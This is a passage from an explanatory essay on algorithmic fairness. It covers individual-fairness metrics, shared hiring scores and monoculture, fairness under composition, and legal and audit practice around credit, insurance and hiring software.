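Another response is to ask for less than the full condition. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, require similar treatment only on average over certain large sets of pairs. If f(x) is the score of person x, each chosen set of pairs must satisfy

average of |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ average of d(x, y) + τ,

where τ is a small allowance for error. A panel only has to supply distances for a random sample of pairs, and the metric can have any form.

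The choice of sets determines how much this protects people. Suppose a steakhouse wants to keep a minority away, and 20% of people in every group are vegetarians. It shows its advertisement to all the vegetarians in the minority and to a random 20% of everyone else, so both groups see it at the same rate. But if the sets include pairs of meat-eaters, one in the minority and one outside it, and the metric treats meat-eaters as alike, the trick fails, because none of the meat-eaters in the minority see the advertisement, while 20% of the other meat-eaters do.

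A limit on the average can also protect many individuals. If the pairs in a set are on average 0.02 apart and τ is 0.03, their scores can differ by at most 0.05 on average. At most a quarter of the pairs can then differ by more than 0.2, since otherwise the average would be higher. Kim and colleagues show that the number of distances the panel has to supply grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so a million sets need about twice as many as a thousand. But halving the smallest set's share of all pairs about doubles the number of pairs the panel has to judge, and halving τ quadruples it. The computing time can also become very long when there are many sets.

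A lender that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people in its records may still violate it for future applicants, because no sample can rule out rare violations. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) therefore require only that a random pair of people be treated fairly with high probability. This weaker property carries over from a large enough sample to the whole population, and they give efficient algorithms for linear and logistic models. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they need the whole metric in advance.

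If 1% of pairs of applicants may break the condition, a lender with 1,000 applicants can break it for 4,995 pairs. Each applicant belongs to 999 pairs, so the lender could treat five people arbitrarily compared with everyone else and stay within the limit. That is a low error rate for a scoring system, but the condition differs from statistical parity because it is meant to protect each individual.

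### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In recent experiments, researchers mostly calculate similarity from the data instead of asking people. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) covers networks in which experts could judge only some of the pairs. The method trains a model to treat the two members of each known similar pair alike, uses that model to guess which other pairs are similar, adds a few random pairs and repeats. On a network of academic authors, it reduced the differences in how the model represented similar people by 91%, from 32,624 to 2,780 on the researchers' scale. Training on only the known pairs reduced them to 8,021. But with the full method, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. On a network of medical papers, the differences fell by about a third and accuracy barely changed.

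A low number on that scale isn't always good, because a model can get one by making everyone look the same. A rival method got down to 21 on the academic network, but its F1 score was only 0.46. The researchers also simulated the "experts" by calculating how similar the members' recorded features were and then hiding most of the answers.

Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, examined how large a difference between predictions a fairness test should tolerate. Researchers often derive this tolerance from each model's own distances, so the test is slightly different for every model. On American intensive care records, the tolerances of four models ranged from 0.275 to 0.416, so a difference of 0.4 between two predictions would fail the test for one model but pass it for another. In a second set of hospital records, one of seven methods rose from last place to first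 when all of them had to meet the same tolerance.

This is a good reason to fix the tolerance before comparing models. It is weaker evidence about how models treat similar patients, because the test draws patients at random and compares predictions for different tasks, such as one patient's risk of death and another's length of stay.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) tests fairness by comparing each person's prediction with the average for similar people, giving more weight to those who are most similar. The table shows results for predicting whether Americans in the Adult census records earned more than $50,000. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy for people who earned more than that and its accuracy for people who didn't.

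| Method | Balanced accuracy | People more than half a point from their neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR, an earlier method | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI, an earlier method | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Penalty for differences within each pair | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Penalty for distance from neighbours' average | 73.7% | 18.1% |

The new penalty did clearly better than SenSeI but about the same as the older penalty on pairs. It also gives each person a number, so an auditor can see whose prediction is far from their neighbours' average. But the average can hide differences, since someone with a prediction of 50% whose two neighbours have 20% and 80% matches it perfectly. A person with no close neighbours also gets a perfect result, because there is nobody to compare them with. Zhao and Ng therefore advise reporting how many people have no close neighbours. This matters for O'Neil's complaint because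 people with unusual histories are among those a score is most likely to misjudge.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) measures similarity between drivers with the Gower distance, a 1971 formula that can combine numbers and categories. For a number such as age, the formula divides the difference between two people by the range of ages in the data. For a category such as region, it counts 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. It then averages the results. If ages in the data span 80 years, two drivers who are 10 years apart in age, have the same type of car and live in different regions have a distance of (0.125 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.375.

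The researchers compared each driver with the most similar other driver in 100,000 policies and calculated how steeply the predicted cost of claims changed with the distance between the two. For the most accurate model, the 95th percentile of this rate was 1,398. Removing gender from the data left it almost unchanged, at 1,400. A model that balanced accuracy against three kinds of fairness reduced it by 9%, to 1,272, while typical prediction error rose by only 0.8%, from 459.1 to 462.7.

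That trade is as good as it looks only if the Gower distance is right. The usual formula gives every detail the same weight, so living in a different region separates two drivers eight times as much as a 10-year difference in age. This ratio comes from the arithmetic, not from a view about what drivers deserve. Boonen and colleagues mention expected claims as a more natural measure of similarity, but a regulator who adopted it would accept the insurer's own idea of which drivers are alike.

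The people affected had not agreed to the metric in any of these four experiments. The researchers computed it from recorded features or from a model's internal representations. The studies that asked people came closer, but neither set out to recruit defendants. Jung and colleagues asked undergraduates about defendants, and Nguyen and colleagues asked paid online participants with university degrees, who could earn a bonus for judgements that matched "common sense".

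## One score used by many institutions, and many scores applied to one person

The Lipschitz condition covers one institution at a time. A regulator and a bank may agree on how similar Maria and Daniel are, but the two applicants can also go to other banks, and later to employers and insurers. How they fare depends on how all those decisions combine.

Scale is one of O'Neil's three tests because she thinks institutions that share a score can all turn away the same person. Employers have always had biases, she writes, but these varied from company to company, so someone rejected by one employer might be hired by another.

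### Kyle Behm and the personality test

Her main example is Kyle Behm, who had taken leave from Vanderbilt University for treatment of bipolar disorder. In 2012, after he had recovered enough to study again, he applied for a minimum-wage job at a Kroger supermarket. A friend who worked there vouched for him, but Kroger never called him for an interview. The friend said a personality test had "red-lighted" him. Its questions resembled those on a test he had taken in hospital, which grades people on five traits, including neuroticism. Behm also applied to Finish Line, Home Depot, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreen and Yum Brands, and none of them hired him.

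O'Neil writes that the companies all used the same test, made by a firm called Kronos. *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, Lauren Weber and Elizabeth Dwoskin's Wall Street Journal report on the case, links only Kroger's and PetSmart's tests to Kronos. Behm may therefore have failed several similar tests rather than the same one, which would have had much the same effect on him.

Seven rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each company hired one applicant in five, an average applicant would have a 21% chance of being rejected by all seven. The direct evidence concerns Kroger, where an employee told Behm that his red score meant he might ignore customers when upset.

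Behm's father, Roland, a lawyer, contacted all seven companies. According to Weber and Dwoskin, most denied wrongdoing but suggested they could find Kyle a job if he took no legal action. O'Neil's book mentions a planned class-action suit, but the Behms filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The EEOC added the charges against Kroger and PetSmart to an existing investigation of personality tests.

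That investigation was slow. Justia's *Equal Emp't Opportunity Comm'n v. Kronos, Inc* (2012) summarises a dispute over an earlier Kroger applicant, who had hearing and speech impairments and scored 40% on a Kronos test. The EEOC had to go to a federal appeals court to get limits lifted on the documents it could demand from Kronos.

Some companies changed their hiring. Kroger cut its test from about 80 personality questions to 12. In December 2017 the Bazelon Center, a mental health law organisation, announced that Lowe's had changed its online screening so that people with mental health disabilities could more readily be considered. Home Depot now lets applicants with intellectual and developmental disabilities ask to skip its online assessment, according to The Arc, a disability organisation that advised it. These changes help later applicants but don't settle whether such a test is a medical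 exam, which the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from using in hiring.

### Ten employers and one score

Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. The share of people rejected by all ten depends on how correlated the employers' decisions are.

| How the employers decide | Applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| Each makes its own independent assessment | 0.01% (about 1 in 10,000) |
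| Each tosses a coin between a shared score and its own assessment | 1.1% |
| All use the shared score | 40% |

The average applicant gets four rejections in every case, so an investigator looking at any one employer would see no difference. Partial sharing does far less damage than complete sharing. If about half the decisions are independent, most people rejected by the shared score will still be accepted by another employer.

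Employers' decisions overlap even without a shared score because employers look for many of the same qualities. Suppose ten employers decide independently, and half the applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at each employer while the other half have a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, and about 0.3% of applicants are rejected by all ten. That is about 29 times the share if every applicant had a 40% chance of rejection at each employer. A high overlap in rejections therefore doesn't prove that a shared algorithm caused it.

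The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman explained why the overlap might matter morally in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022). They argued that an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a serious wrong, but that it becomes one when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, arbitrarily shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. As Hedden and Raghavan summarise Creel's view, people in that position could reasonably reject the arrangement if an easy alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to someone else.

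Hedden and Raghavan reply that it matters who gets a job, not who passes the screening. If ten people compete for six jobs and employers fill them all, four people go without, whether or not the employers share a ranking. This is a good answer for a single round of hiring. But if the same six jobs reopen every year, a fixed shared ranking leaves out the same four people every time. With a new independent ranking each year, a given person's chance of missing out five years in a row would be about 1%.

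### How a better test can lead to worse hiring

Shared tools can also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that employers can each gain by adopting a more accurate shared tool and yet hire weaker candidates as a group.

In an invented example, two employers each hire one person from the same three applicants, only two of whom are suitable, and chance decides which employer picks first. An employer's own managers rank the unsuitable applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% of the time and last 40% of the time. A software ranking never puts that applicant first, and puts them second 55% of the time and last 45% of the time, so it is more accurate.

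If both employers rely on managers, whose mistakes are independent, the employer that picks first hires the unsuitable applicant 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second employer's managers prefer the unsuitable applicant to the remaining suitable one 40% of the time, so the unsuitable applicant gets a job 52% of the time overall. If both employers use the software, the first always hires a suitable applicant, but the second takes the next applicant on the same list, who is unsuitable 55% of the time.

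The table gives each employer's chance of hiring the unsuitable applicant, averaged over who picks first.

| | Rival uses managers | Rival uses software |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses managers | 26% | 30% |
| Employer uses software | 11% | 27.5% |

An employer is better off using the software whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each makes a bad hire 27.5% of the time instead of 26%, because the employer that picks later no longer benefits from a fresh opinion.

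Neither employer can fix this alone, because giving up the software would raise its own risk to 30%. The vendor could fix it by selling the employers two equally accurate models whose mistakes were independent. The unsuitable applicant would then get a job 27.5% of the time instead of 55%.

The loss in this example is small, and such losses may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when employers share advice, and finds no serious risk in the kind of market it models. But total welfare can stay high even when the same few people are always left out.

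### Measuring the overlap

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how much different systems' failures overlap. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of good borrowers would be refused by both, so if the real figure is 3%, the ratio is 3. In the paper's experiments, the failures of systems trained on the same data reliably overlapped more.

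Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech, and found some people whom every available system misclassified. When one system improved, the benefit went mostly to people whom another system already classified correctly, so the improvement did little for those whom every system misclassified.

The best evidence on hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which the researchers count as rejections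 because employers rarely look further at such applicants.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with roughly 3% if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with roughly 0.02%. In their own comparison, which accounts for how rejection rates vary by position, the researchers also found more overlap in rejections than chance would produce.

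Employers rarely shared exactly the same model. A likelier cause is that pymetrics stores a person's results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant for most of a year. The company could reduce this problem on its own by letting people play again sooner.

It is harder to say how much of the overlap is unfair, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability. They compared the records with an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, whose rejections looked independent of one another. But those researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that make real people's results overlap. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the overlap came from relying on one vendor.

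The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations, but most people never apply that widely. When the researchers simulated applications to related positions, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In this market, the shared vendor seems to make the search longer for some applicants without shutting anyone out completely, though a longer search can still be a serious hardship for someone without savings.

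Pooling many employers' results can hide racial gaps too. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may look for discrimination when it falls below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 10.6% of them had ratios significantly below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators check each position and obtain vendors' records, since an employer can't see what happened to its applicants elsewhere.

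Employers have also begun to use language models to rank résumés. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulates employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If ten employers' rankings were unrelated, about 5.6% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, somewhat more applicants got no interview when all employers used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when employers chose models at random. Buying from different companies may therefore not make employers' decisions independent. The simulation ignored applicants' suitability and the fact that each person can take only one job, so it doesn't show how many people would end up unemployed.

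### Adding chance to a shared score

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add some randomness. Suppose ten employers use a vendor's score that rejects the lowest-scoring 40% of applicants. The vendor could instead give the 20% just below the cut-off a 30% chance of acceptance at each employer, drawn separately each time, and the 20% just above it a 70% chance. Each employer would still reject 40% on average, but the share rejected by all ten would fall from 40% to about 21%.

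This works only if the vendor draws separately for each employer. If it drew once and sent every employer the same result, 40% would still fail everywhere, though some of them would be different people. A random draw also doesn't help someone who scores far below the cut-off, as Behm may have. Someone whose score is that wrong needs the employer to change the questions or offer another way to apply.

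### Ten lenders that each comply

Problems can also arise when institutions make their decisions separately. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

Take two applicants, Ana and Ben, at distance 0.1. Each of ten lenders approves Ana with a probability of 10% and never approves Ben. Every lender complies, because the difference is exactly 0.1. If the lenders decide independently, Ana's chance of getting at least one loan is

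1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

while Ben's is zero. The distance between them would allow a gap of 10 percentage points, but the actual gap is 65.

Dwork and Ilvento define OR fairness as the requirement that two people's chances of at least one acceptance differ by no more than the distance between them. It suits goods such as a home loan or a college place, where one acceptance brings most of the benefit. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any task with a non-trivial metric, some set of individually fair decision rules violates this requirement.

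Small differences grow most when the chances of approval are low. If each lender had a 60% chance of approving Ana and a 50% chance of approving Ben, both would almost certainly have got a loan. With ten identical lenders, a small gap in approval rates leads to a larger gap in the chance of getting at least one loan when each lender's approval rate is below about 23%, and a smaller gap when it is higher.

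Dwork and Ilvento also give a condition under which adding a lender preserves OR fairness. Suppose the existing lenders together satisfy OR fairness and give everyone at least an even chance of a loan, and the new lender satisfies the Lipschitz condition and also gives everyone at least an even chance. Each person's chance of being refused by everybody is then the chance that all the existing lenders refuse multiplied by the chance that the new one does, and neither chance is above one half. If two people are at distance d, each of these chances differs between them by at most d, so the products differ by at most d/2 + d/2 = d.

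That reassurance doesn't apply to people whom most lenders refuse, who are the people O'Neil worries about. Poorer applicants may also apply to fewer places. If every lender gives two identical people a 10% chance, the one who can afford one application fee has a 10% chance of getting a loan, and the one who can afford ten has a 65% chance.

A regulator could divide the permitted difference among the lenders. If each of the ten lenders' approval rates for Ana and Ben could differ by only 1 percentage point, and each approved Ana 1% of the time and Ben never, Ana's chance of getting at least one loan would be 9.6%. No lender can work out its share alone, because it doesn't know how many others the applicants will try. The limit would also be needlessly strict for people who apply to only one lender.

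The ten lenders could also satisfy OR fairness by sharing one random draw. Ana would then have a 10% chance of getting all ten approvals and a 90% chance of getting none, so the gap between her and Ben would be only 10 points. But she would be much worse off than before, and Ben would be no better off. A regulator that looked only at the gap between similar people could encourage the shared scores that O'Neil fears. It would also have to count how many people are refused everywhere.

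Checking one institution at a time can also make a system look unfair when it treats people alike. Suppose Ana and Ben are similar applicants, and one lender approves only Ana while another approves only Ben. Both lenders break the Lipschitz condition, but each applicant gets exactly one loan. If the terms are the same, the system treats them alike.

### When decisions compete for the same place

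Online advertisers compete for space on a person's screen. Suppose a recruiter bids 50% of the time for each of two equally qualified women, one of whom has just had a baby. A seller of household goods bids 80% of the time for the new mother and 20% of the time for the other woman, and always outbids the recruiter when both bid. The new mother then sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the other woman sees it 40% of the time, even though the recruiter has treated them identically and the seller may have good reason to think that they want different things.

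Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker that found this sort of effect in practice. Advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the same people. A recruiter that noticed it was reaching too few women might raise its bids for all women. But unless it outbid the seller, most of the extra advertisements would go to women without babies. The recruiter could then reach equal numbers of men and women while still missing new mothers, and it may have no lawful way to find out who they are.

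The website that runs the auction can solve the problem by first picking an advertiser by lottery, with the same odds for every visitor, and only then letting that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. With even odds, each woman sees the job advertisement 25% of the time. Dwork and Ilvento call this method RandomizeThenClassify. The advertisers do not need to cooperate, but the website fills fewer of its spaces, on average 50% instead of 75% in this example. A website paid for each advertisement would therefore have little reason to adopt the method unless a regulator required it.

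Applicants also compete with each other. Suppose an employer with one vacancy interviews three equally good people in the order they apply. It gives each of the first two a 50% chance when it interviews them, and hires the third if it has rejected both. The first applicant then has a 50% chance of getting the job, and the others have 25% each. People with friends at the company tend to hear about vacancies early, so they benefit from the order even if every interview is fair.

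The employer can correct this on its own by waiting until all the applications are in and shuffling them, which gives each person a one-in-three chance. It can't do this if it must answer each applicant immediately. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method of filling a fixed number of places can guarantee fairness if the employer doesn't know how many people will apply and someone could manipulate their order.

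## Secrecy, appeals and audits in practice

Kyle Behm learned why Kroger had turned him down for a job only because a friend worked there. Most people with a bad score have no such friend, so they depend on what the law lets them see and dispute. Even people who can see their own score can't tell how the system scores others, so auditors and regulators need to check that.

### Teachers and borrowers

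The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a value-added model much like Washington's. The software company SAS kept the code secret, the district did not check the results, and teachers had no way to recalculate their own scores. Their union sued, and its expert got limited access to the software but couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also said it would not rerun the analysis to correct one teacher's score, partly because a rerun could change everyone else's.

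In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that the secrecy around their scores denied them due process. Due process is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, such as a job under contract. Smith rejected their separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use quite imprecise methods. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not verify.

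The ruling supports O'Neil's complaint about opacity, but its scope is limited because due process binds governments, not companies like Kroger. Openness also would not have stopped luck from distorting scores based on small classes.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to tell her so and name the agency that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires the lender to give her specific reasons, such as balances too close to her credit limits. O'Shaughnessy (2023) used these explanations as a case study and argued that researchers' techniques for explaining models are often too complex or too uncertain to satisfy the law.

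Two recent cases show where these rights are weak. The first concerns the right to dispute an error, which is of little use if the agency doesn't investigate. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) summarises the case. A woman said her credit report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited the fees back to her. She accused three credit agencies of failing to investigate properly when she complained, and a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss her case.

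In the other case, borrowers would have struggled to find the mistake, because every entry in a borrower's file can be correct while the score is wrong. According to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that a coding error at a credit agency had altered some of the scores it sent out over about three weeks in 2022. In August 2026, more than four years after the error, a court in Georgia gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement.

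### Two European judgments

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but even then the person can ask for human review and contest the result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it refused to disclose the weights, calling them a trade secret. The court rejected the credit agencies' argument that they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. Under that argument, the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked, while the agency could say that it hadn't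 decided anything.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what companies must tell people about automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, in a form she could understand, so a complicated formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. For Maria, that could mean learning that her estimated default risk of 8% would have been 6% without the late payment. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

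These rights go further than American credit law because they cover the scoring method as well as the data. But a lender may avoid them by arguing that an employee made the decision and that the score was only one of several things she considered, which an applicant would find hard to disprove.

### Workday and Eightfold

American job applicants have fewer rights of this kind, but two lawsuits may change that. In the older one, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. Many large employers use Workday's software to handle applications. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success.

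The judge, Rita Lin, has let most of the case go ahead. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she refused to dismiss a claim that the software can screen people out for "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

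More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it said would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, since each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.

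That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected and would report much the same from any employer. A useful comparison would need all applicants, including those who got jobs. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. Leaving age out of the records may keep it out of the decisions, but it also makes age discrimination very hard to prove. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

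The case against Eightfold, which also makes hiring software, doesn't depend on showing bias. Two applicants sued in January 2026, saying that the company builds profiles of job seekers from sources such as social media, location data and cookies (JD Supra, *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*), and uses them to rate each person's "likelihood of success". The profiles may also label someone a "team player" or an "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). These are e-scores for jobs, and the applicants argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers them. If so, Eightfold should have told people about the profiles and given them a chance to correct mistakes.

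Damages for wilful violations run from $100 to $1,000 each (National Law Review), so a class of a million people could claim at least $100 million. Eightfold says it uses only data candidates share or its customers provide. In July 2026 it was still asking a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it sells software and is not a credit reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

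In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending, supported the applicants' reading by saying that the Act covered algorithmic scores used in hiring. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. If the applicants won, job seekers would have roughly the rights that O'Neil praises in the FICO system, but employers could still reject someone because of an accurate profile.

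### O'Neil's audit method

None of these rights would tell Maria whether the bank treats people like her worse than others. O'Neil's auditing firm, ORCAA, has a method for finding out, which ORCAA's *Explainable Fairness* (2022) presents in slides. O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel (2024), in *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing*, later took it up in a law review. The principle is that no group should do better than another on average unless a valid reason accounts for the difference. An audit has five steps:

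1. Choose an outcome, such as who gets a loan or how much they pay.
2. Work out which group each person belongs to, usually by estimating it.
3. Measure the gap in the outcome between groups.
4. If there is a gap, let the company propose legitimate factors that might explain it, and decide which to accept.
5. Measure the gap again after allowing for those factors.

ORCAA's main example is car insurance, where the outcome is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that the insurer pays back in claims. If a driver pays $1,000 and the insurer can expect to pay $800 on her claims, her loss ratio is 80%. The other 20% covers the insurer's expenses and profit. This measure is useful because a group that has more accidents may pay more in premiums but also receives more in claims. The loss ratio therefore leaves out differences in risk and shows whether the insurer keeps a larger share of some customers'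 premiums than of others'.

Insurers rarely record race, so the auditor estimates it from each customer's name and address. ORCAA's example then sets a variable, Race, to 1 for customers who are probably White, Asian or Pacific Islander and to 0 for everyone else. A regression finds the line that best fits the data:

loss ratio = c + β₁ × Race + error.

Here β₁ is the gap between the two groups. The audit ends if this gap is very small or could easily be due to chance.

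If the gap is 7 percentage points, the insurer might answer that every policy costs $100 to administer, which is 20% of a $500 premium on a cheap car but only 10% of a $1,000 premium on an expensive one. Owners of cheap cars therefore get back a smaller share of their premiums for a reason that has nothing to do with race. The table shows invented loss ratios for such an insurer. In the first group 80% of customers have expensive cars, compared with 40% in the other.

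| | White, Asian and Pacific Islander customers | Other customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap cars | 70% | 67% | 3 points |
| Expensive cars | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| All cars | 78% | 71% | 7 points |

Adding the car's value to the regression shows that 4 of the 7 points come from the cars people drive. The other 3 remain among people with similar cars, so the insurer still has to explain them.

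In ORCAA's example the insurer also gets FICO scores accepted as a legitimate factor, and the last regression is

loss ratio = c + β₁ × Race + β₂ × Value + β₃ × FICO + error.

If β₁ is still large, the insurer has "an unexplained disparity in outcomes". If FICO accounts for 2 of the last 3 points, only 1 is left and the regulator might drop the matter. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether FICO is a legitimate control. In her book, O'Neil objected strongly to the use of credit scores in car insurance, citing a finding that Florida drivers with clean records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more than drivers with excellent credit and a drink-driving conviction.

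The slides propose a balancing test for such factors. The auditor divides the share of variation in loss ratios that the factor explains by the share of the factor's variation that race explains. If credit scores explain 2% of the variation in loss ratios and race explains 8% of the variation in credit scores, the result is 0.25. The regulator sets the lowest acceptable result and a limit on how closely the factors, separately and together, may track race. ORCAA leaves all these thresholds blank.

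This test has a flaw. Suppose the insurer takes a larger profit from everyone with poor credit, perhaps because they are less likely to shop around. Credit scores will then predict loss ratios well, which helps them pass the test, and adding them to the regression will shrink the racial gap. The overcharging itself would then be treated as a legitimate reason for the gap. Jacob Appel of ORCAA seems to have noticed a related problem. In a note on the slides, he suggests accepting a factor such as car value if it clearly causes higher expenses, then adds that "we need to figure this out". Such a rule would allow the $100 administrative cost but not the extra profit.

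Estimating race adds another source of error, as it did when VantageScore checked its own credit score for bias.

The method's great advantage is that it makes the argument over legitimate factors public. An insurer has to name its reasons one at a time, and a regulator that asks the same of every insurer can see which insurers lag behind. Negotiating which factors are legitimate also involves deciding which differences between people should count, so it addresses much of the same question as the metric of Dwork and colleagues. But the audit compares only averages, so, like base rate tracking, it can miss a wrong done to one person.

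The earthmover distance has already been used in this sort of audit. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), slides about O'Neil's method on a California State Assembly website, uses a settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department as a case study. The government had accused Meta's advertising system of showing housing advertisements unequally by race and sex. Under the settlement, Meta compares the people who were eligible to see an advertisement with the people who saw it. If women were 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the actual one, the distance is 8 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the distance to 10 points or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An independent reviewer checked the figures. The settlement uses a measure from the paper but doesn't require Meta to show that it meets the paper's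 condition of treating similar people alike.

### What American lenders test

Lenders have run fairness tests for longer than anyone else. Since the 1970s, American law has forbidden two forms of discrimination in credit. Disparate treatment is deciding on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is using a practice that harms a protected group more than others without a good business reason, regardless of the lender's intent.

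For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders check their models. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. The team usually starts by ranking models by risk, with those that approve or price loans at the top, and then checks each model's data for protected characteristics and close proxies for them. Some lenders keep lists of green, yellow and red variables and forbid modellers to use the red ones.

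The riskiest models also get a test for disparate impact. A common measure is the ratio of the groups' approval rates, which Bommasani and colleagues also used for job applicants. Another divides the gap between the groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores, so a gap of 40 points with a spread of 100 gives 0.4. One lawyer's institution instead compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rate and considered the model low risk if it did not widen the existing gap. This standard resembles the base rate tracking that Eva defends.

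Nobody in the study described using a Lipschitz test, which checks whether a lender treats similar applicants alike. Black and colleagues cite "Fairness Through Awareness", but every test they report compares groups. With 35 interviews, they can't rule out that some lender uses a Lipschitz test. Still, regulators never supplied the public metric that the test would need, and lenders said they mostly did what regulators expected.

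If a model fails, many lenders look for a "less discriminatory" one that predicts about as well. Most remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs of borrowers correctly and has an approval ratio of 0.75. Without the variable for time at current address, it might rank 79.5% correctly and have a ratio of 0.82. A lender that tolerates a 1% loss of performance would switch. Several lenders tolerate no loss and would keep the old model. One specialist complained that the same lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it.

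A few institutions go much further, building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Several participants said that dropping variables one by one no longer works on complex models because the remaining variables carry the same information, a problem known as redundant encoding.

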